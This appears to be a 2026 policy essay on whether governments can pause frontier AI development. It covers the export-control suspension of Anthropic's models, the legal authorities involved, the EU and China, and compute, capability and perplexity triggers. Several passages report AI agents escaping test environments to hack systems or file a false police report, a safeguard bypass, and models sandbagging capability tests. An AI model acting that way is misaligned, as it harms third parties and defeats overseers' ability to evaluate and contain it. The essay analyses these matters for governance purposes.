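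Internal test results are the best explanation, since Jain named specific faults. OpenAI had also begun to slow down well before September. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. The company learned of the attack a week after it happened. It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it improved its monitoring and test isolation, according to Fortune (2026).

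Public pressure probably mattered as well. The attack had embarrassed OpenAI, and the September announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But the Wall Street Journal broke the news before OpenAI confirmed it, which makes it less likely that the announcement was staged as a public gesture.

An expected law is the weakest explanation for the decision, because no pending ban threatened the model. But in June the government had directly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

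Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. In August it still insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic was therefore responding to its own standards.

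The prospect of a law may have helped persuade Anthropic to start complying early rather than rush to finish. Amodei describes the company's recent measures as first steps towards voluntarily following the law he proposes. That law would test and slow new models without banning them, so a company gains little by finishing just before it passes. A company that already complies will also find the law easier to live with than its competitors will.

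Public pressure is possible here too, since Amodei revealed the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. One commenter under StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have used its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Anthropic's embedded evaluators should be able to check this.

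Neither delay is good evidence against the anticipation effect. The chance of a moratorium before either company finished its next model was probably well below 10 per cent, because the president opposed strict regulation and the new Congress was not yet sitting. At those odds, even a developer that cared only about profit would have had no reason to rush.

There appears to be no documented case of a frontier developer hurrying to finish a model before an expected ban. This is weak evidence that developers wouldn't do so, because no government has come close to imposing a ban. A rush would also be hard to recognise, because companies are already hurrying to beat each other and none would want to advertise that it was trying to beat a ban.

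Researchers could adapt Norman and Schlenker's method to look for a rush, comparing a prediction market's daily odds of a moratorium with the cost of renting AI chips. If developers were rushing, the price of chips for immediate use should rise when a moratorium became more likely, while the price of contracts starting a year or two later should fall.

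## Legal powers to stop a private developer, and their use in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models from foreign nationals, and within hours the company switched them off for everyone. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced AI. The episode is the best available evidence of what a state can do to a frontier developer under existing law.

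### From the executive order to the shutdown

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order credits him with freeing the industry from regulation and refers to America's "global AI dominance", so it recognises a race. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which new models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

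Participation is voluntary, and section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model. Officials had 60 days to work out the details, so no procedure existed when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, who were to use it to defend computer systems. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

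Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on Thursday during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

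By Anthropic's account, the government phoned at 1 pm on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, News Times (2026) reported.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about ten o'clock that evening it had shut down both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

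### Two accounts of the bypass

Fortune (2026) reported David Sacks's account of the government's side that weekend. He said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the bypass, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

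Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass. The bypass had exposed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything new. It later tested several models on the most serious item in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one flaw, and all of them could produce the demonstration.

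The technical evidence mostly favours Anthropic. The company ran those tests itself, but it also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the company improved them.

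The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because Anthropic's is mainly about how dangerous the bypass was and Sacks's is about how the company behaved when officials asked it to act. A government can reasonably want a product off the market while it investigates, but a company given 90 minutes and no details can hardly fix a fault or show that there isn't one.

The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, and one of them was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic had also been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models.

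Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI, which Anthropic also cites in its own defence.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June. He let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the list had over 100 American companies and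 federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three promises by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his final letter: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these promises.

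The order's effects outlasted it. Anthropic now gives the government early access to models that make a material advance in areas relevant to national security. OpenAI received no such letter, but it began the staggered release of GPT-5.6 that the government had requested on the day the order was partially lifted, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. A congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

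Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that this makes the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. They represented a customer that sued over the order, so they are not neutral, but Kessler's answer supports their argument. Section 3(c) doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what officials can do under that section of the executive order. Another section preserves the powers Congress has given each department.

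### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exporting "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item.

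BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. Because that takes time, it can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Other departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said they were not required to review the Anthropic letter, and they did not review it.

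Export law could apply inside Anthropic's offices because of the deemed-export rule. If a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. For example, giving a controlled design to an Indian engineer in San Francisco counts as exporting it to India. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreigners under the rule.

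Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported capabilities gave this concern a factual basis. But they know of no precedent for using the provision against all foreigners, and it is hard to see how a risk from Chinese military intelligence justifies cutting off a hospital in Canada.

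The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for this power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler's testimony suggests that at least the interagency part did not happen.

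### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, they send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and receive an answer, but the model's weights stay where they are. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology."

BIS had long treated this kind of access as outside its rules. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting foreigners use software in the cloud was not an export if they received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with access to an ordinary program. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a programmer's source code translated for a computer to run, even though a skilled person can laboriously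 work out the source code from it. By the article's reasoning, if giving a foreigner the whole running program does not release the technology behind it, giving them a few answers from a model is even less likely to do so.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that the House also thought BIS lacked that authority.

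The first of the government's two possible replies is that foreign developers could copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. But the treatment of object code suggests that the mere possibility of laborious extraction does not count as a release.

The other reply is better. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains the information someone needs to build a hacking tool already on the control list. The user clearly receives the answer. But this argument would justify controlling only the dangerous answers. To block all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not hold those answers back, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

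Lawyers disagreed about the order. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless set out the case for it, which is that export law has always covered intangible technology and exists to govern dual-use capabilities like frontier models. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research group, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock is probably right about ordinary customers, because the government would have to argue against its own published opinions. It would have a much stronger case for controlling the weights, but controlling them would not have stopped any foreign customer from using Fable 5.

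### A lawsuit without a ruling

No court settled whether the order was lawful. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order, arguing that it went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

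Legion would have struggled to win in court even with good arguments. Congress exempted most decisions under the act from the usual rules for challenging a government agency in court, and judges tend to defer to the executive on exports. A challenger must show that officials acted wholly outside the statute or violated the Constitution.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, perhaps because, as Bove suggests, open hostility with the administration could have hindered its share sale. But the company was already suing over an earlier dispute, which began when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the administration responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", telling all federal agencies to stop using its products and barring defence contractors from doing business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled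 that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". Fortune expected the government to fight the ruling.

That judgment took six months, and the June order lasted less than three weeks. A government can therefore stop sales briefly even when it may lack the legal power to do so, because the company obeys to avoid penalties and the order ends before a judge decides. A judge can suspend an order early, but only if somebody asks. But companies affected by a moratorium of several years would all have the time and motive to get a ruling.

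### Access and training

The June order stopped people from using two trained models, but it did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. The company still needed no licence to run its data centres.

The order's ban on foreign staff, which lasted two weeks, came closest to affecting development. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign-born and need the models for their work. Rozenshtein points out that even a control on weights alone would shut out employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and would make it very hard for American companies to attract foreign researchers. A president could slow development a good deal this way, but a company with enough American engineers could continue, and some foreign engineers might go home and work for a competitor.

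Blocking sales also affects training, because a model that nobody can buy brings in no revenue to pay for its successor. The prospect of such orders gives developers less reason to rush a model out before a ban. However, the company can still use the blocked model internally to help develop the next one. Amodei's speed limit is meant to slow that use, but an export control does not restrict it as long as the people using the model are American.

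### The Defense Production Act

A president would need another power to halt training itself. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies fill government orders before others. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

The Defense Production Act is mainly a law for getting things made. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use it against Anthropic in February, he wanted the company to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms, not to stop work. The Biden administration had used the act to make developers report their large training runs, but not to halt those runs.

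The power to allocate could stop private training indirectly. A president could assign the chips in private data centres to a government AI project and leave the companies with too few for a large training run. This is close to the private-only moratorium that Tomasik imagined. Using the act to leave chips idle would be much harder, because the president would have to explain how that helps national defence. Before using the act to control the civilian market, the president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply.

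In October 1942 the War Production Board used its wartime allocation powers to close American gold mines, hoping that the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The owners sought compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had stopped the work without taking the mines for itself. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, a developer ordered to stop training would get no compensation, while one whose data centre the government took over probably would. Courts might be less deferential to the government outside a world war.

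The free-speech objection is weak here, since an order about chips applies regardless of a model's output. The delegated-power objection is much stronger. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. More recently the Court has developed the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. Shutting down the training of frontier models would surely count as such a decision, and a 1950 law about military supplies does not clearly permit it.

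### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions, looks more promising at first. Once the president declares an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government could argue that foreign investment in Anthropic or OpenAI brings the company's property under the act.

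The difficulty is that the act requires a foreign threat. It suits measures to stop China from stealing a model, but it fits poorly if the fear is that an American company will lose control of its own AI in Virginia, because nothing foreign is causing that danger. Declaring a race with China makes it easier to use the act against transfers to China, but does little to help a president who wants to stop training at home.

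The act also forbids controls on "informational materials", such as books and films. Courts relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. According to the Harvard essay, this law is an even shakier basis for the June order than export control. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. The Court is therefore unlikely to read that word as giving him the power to stop American companies from training models.

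### A new statute

Congress could remove most of this doubt by passing a law that lets an agency stop a training run and specifies the evidence and procedure required. Amodei has asked for such a power, and Congress placed nuclear energy under government control through the Atomic Energy Act. The major questions doctrine would no longer be much of an obstacle, because Congress would have explicitly authorized the agency to act. Congress would still have to give the agency a standard to apply, but courts have accepted quite loose ones.

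Developers would probably lose a claim for compensation if the halt were temporary. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically amount to taking the owners' land. Courts instead weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the kind of action the government took. AI companies would struggle on the second point, since their chief executives have spent years warning that AI might be catastrophic and asking for regulation.

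Whether a law would survive a free-speech challenge depends more on how Congress writes it. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court struck down licensing rules for publishing encryption code, but it later withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are also protected. A law requiring a licence to publish a model would therefore face a serious challenge. A limit on training would be easier to defend, because it would restrict computation regardless of what the finished model might write.

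The Supreme Court has also accepted heavy restrictions when Congress gives a security reason unrelated to what is being said. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it shut down in the United States, even though some 170 million Americans used it.

Judge Lin objected to the government punishing a company for its opinions, so a halt would be most open to legal challenge if it appeared to do the same. A limit on a single company that had just quarrelled with the president would raise far more suspicion of this than a limit on every frontier developer. The June order applied only to Anthropic. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the level Mythos set, but Anthropic's tests of the reported bypass make that claim harder to believe.

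A new statute could also remove powers to stop a developer. In the same week as the June order, lawmakers released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create the first federal framework for AI and, for three years, override US states' laws on developing models, according to the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka. If Congress overrode the states without creating a federal power to halt training, developers would be freer than before.

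### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents and test a model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

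The European Commission's powers have a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's letter because they rest on a published statute and companies can challenge their use in court. They are also slower and don't extend beyond the EU. OpenAI could withdraw a model from the European market and continue training its successor in Texas. The Commission's main leverage is the money companies would lose by leaving that market.

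The act also exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, which matters a great deal for a halt. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of their test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts the tests outside the act.

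The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an agent that breaks into another company's computers is operating in those conditions. But the act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not easily describe an escape. The Commission would have a stronger case if the agents ran on a model that was already on sale, because providers of the riskiest models must keep assessing them and report serious incidents. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, however, the EU can stop a company from selling a dangerous model but not from building it.

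### China

China's formal rules have a similar gap, because they exempt companies and institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Companies that offer it to the Chinese public have had to follow content and security rules since August 2023, and services able to sway public opinion need a security assessment.

Beijing can also act without these rules. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, state funds hold small stakes with board seats in some of them, and regulators can summon executives at any time. In November 2020 officials stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told China's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Such an instruction affects training directly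 and needs no new law, and a court is unlikely to overturn it.

China therefore has the easiest means of halting its own developers, if its leaders want to. American officials used a somewhat similar method in June, when they sent one company a private letter without explanation and then granted it a reprieve that depends on good behaviour. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through such letters instead of general rules. Unlike Chinese companies, however, American companies can go to court, and Anthropic had already won there once.

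### The November lawsuit

Nonprofits have since sought a halt without the president or Congress. On 12 November 2026 the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court. They want a judge to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

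The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets a court order a company to stop them. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they name five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. An order against either would cover the work that the June controls did not restrict.

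Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists things AI agents have already done, such as sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

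These quotations show that the companies knew of the danger, but not that the law forbids what they are doing. To call a practice unlawful under this statute, a plaintiff has to point to some other law that it breaks. The nonprofits can cite the incidents because hacking a website is plainly illegal, but no statute makes it illegal to train a very capable model. They could instead argue that the practice is unfair, a vaguer standard, but California judges sometimes refuse to apply this law when doing so would mean setting complicated economic policy. Stopping the development of frontier AI seems like the kind of case where they would refuse.

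The nonprofits must also show that they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it has had to spend staff time responding to the practice. By 13 November no company had filed a response and no judge had ruled.

If the nonprofits win anything, it is more likely to be a narrow order, such as one requiring companies to isolate their tests better, than a freeze. A freeze would bind only the companies they sued and would face years of appeals, and Congress could end it by overriding state law. The judge would also have to define recursive self-improvement precisely enough for engineers to know which experiments to cancel.

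## What a moratorium must define, measure and enforce

A government with clear legal power to halt AI development would still face the same difficulty as the judge in the California lawsuit, because it would have to tell engineers which work is forbidden. It needs a trigger, a fact about a model or a company that brings the halt into effect and that inspectors can check. The main candidates are the computation used in training, the model's measured abilities, how well it predicts text, and how much AI contributes to building its successor.

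### Training computation

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. For a language model, the standard estimate of that computation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only the active ones. A model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

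6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is just above 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, uses the same threshold in its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law.

This trigger lets a regulator forbid a run before it starts, because the company already knows roughly how much computation the run will need. Inspectors can also check the company's figure against its hardware. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would need about 35 days to train the model above.

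But better algorithms let developers train an equally good model with less computation, so a fixed threshold becomes looser every year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁶ loosens as follows.

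| Years after the law | A run of 10²⁶ operations is worth as much as an original run of | Threshold needed to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 8.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate rests on models released up to 2023, and progress may be faster now that AI does some of the research. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the 10²⁶ figure includes the later stages of training, although a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may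 still have exceeded it.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth of the 10²⁶ that President Biden's order used in October 2023. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold cut makes up for about 27 months, but Anthropic's recommendation came 32 months after the order. The lower threshold would therefore be looser than Biden's was when he signed the order.

Lowering the threshold also makes inspection harder. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about a month on 10,000 of the same chips, and inspectors would have many more data centres of that size to watch.

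### Measured capability

A regulator could instead test what models can do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that triggers based on a model's characteristics, such as its training computation, may go out of date quickly, because a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Tests can account for both if the testers have the same tools as the company's engineers.

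The drawback is that nobody can test a model before it exists. If a company finds that its new model is over the limit, the regulator can forbid its use but has to protect the weights from theft for as long as the company keeps them. Testing at intervals during training would give some warning.

Companies might also train a model to do badly on the test. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out abilities it already has, and by searching the company's research records for attempts to hide them. Auditors would need far more access for this than for an ordinary test.

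### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that accounts for improvements in algorithms and that a company can measure before a model's training is complete. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Better models have lower loss and perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test text, which gives a perplexity of 2.7, about the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

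Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI methods harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If so, better prediction should come before new abilities. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and a later model with a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants companies to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

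Like Altman and Brockman, he names no first limit in his essay, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Choosing one would be hard. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who set the limit at 0.72 could not say which abilities that would prevent.

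Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it alone.

His main objection is that loss measures only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

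Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of its recent incidents.

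OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz observes that the company's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in those years came from training done after pretraining, so a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed it.

But Pachocki proposed using perplexity alongside other measures, and Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A limit on loss could still be useful as one of several measures, because it would give a warning before a company spends months on later training.

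The proposals differ more seriously over who checks the results. Kaplan's post includes evaluators embedded in companies, while OpenAI's essays mention no outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so equal scores at OpenAI and Anthropic don't necessarily mean the models are equally good. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently.

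### Defining self-improvement

A ban on recursive self-improvement would target the danger that many supporters of pacing worry about most, but Lorica (2026) objects in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that nobody has defined what the ban would cover. He asks whether it would apply to a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or to one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

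The objection is strong because AI already does both kinds of work at the leading companies. A ban on all AI assistance would be clear but would disrupt ordinary programming. If the ban covered only self-improvement "without human involvement", a company could easily meet the wording of the rule by having an employee approve each step without understanding it.

Several organisations want to measure automated AI research before regulating it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. Under ARI's blueprint, developers would send the federal government confidential quarterly reports on automated research and disclose any material change within four business days. IFP, a Washington think tank, would have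 the government specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources to other work, such as serving customers. The government would still have to write the list of dangerous activities, but such a list is easier to enforce than a general ban on self-improvement.

### What inspectors can see

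Chips are the easiest thing to track. A few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so a government can start from sales records and follow each shipment to a data centre. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, because they need building permits and grid connections. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would draw roughly 140 megawatts with cooling, as much as a small city.

Electricity bills show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could tell the difference by measuring traffic between the chips, which follows different patterns during training, or by reading records of what each group of chips was doing. Company staff can explain those records, and whistleblowers can report work missing from them.

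Judging how a company uses its models in research requires people inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already has the kind of access at Anthropic that Amodei wants every frontier company to grant. Such evaluators could compare records with what engineers do. Their independence depends partly on who pays them. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky securities got top grades.

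In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that people can verify, report and independently audit. This is plausible for limits on computing power, where an auditor can compare a company's records with its hardware, but much less so for a general ban on self-improvement, because two honest auditors could look at the same experiment and disagree about whether it broke the rule.

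If auditors find a violation, ARI would let the government go to court to block development, internal use or release. The company would get a hearing, but a training run can finish in weeks, so the court would need the power to stop the run while the case continued.

### The AI Futures Project's proposals

Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how advanced AI might develop. In August 2026, after about a week's work, they published four ways for the US government to control how fast US companies develop AI. They believe the government could begin with almost no preparation, though preparing would make the rules cheaper and more effective.

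In a temporary pause, companies would stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to make them use all their computing power for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

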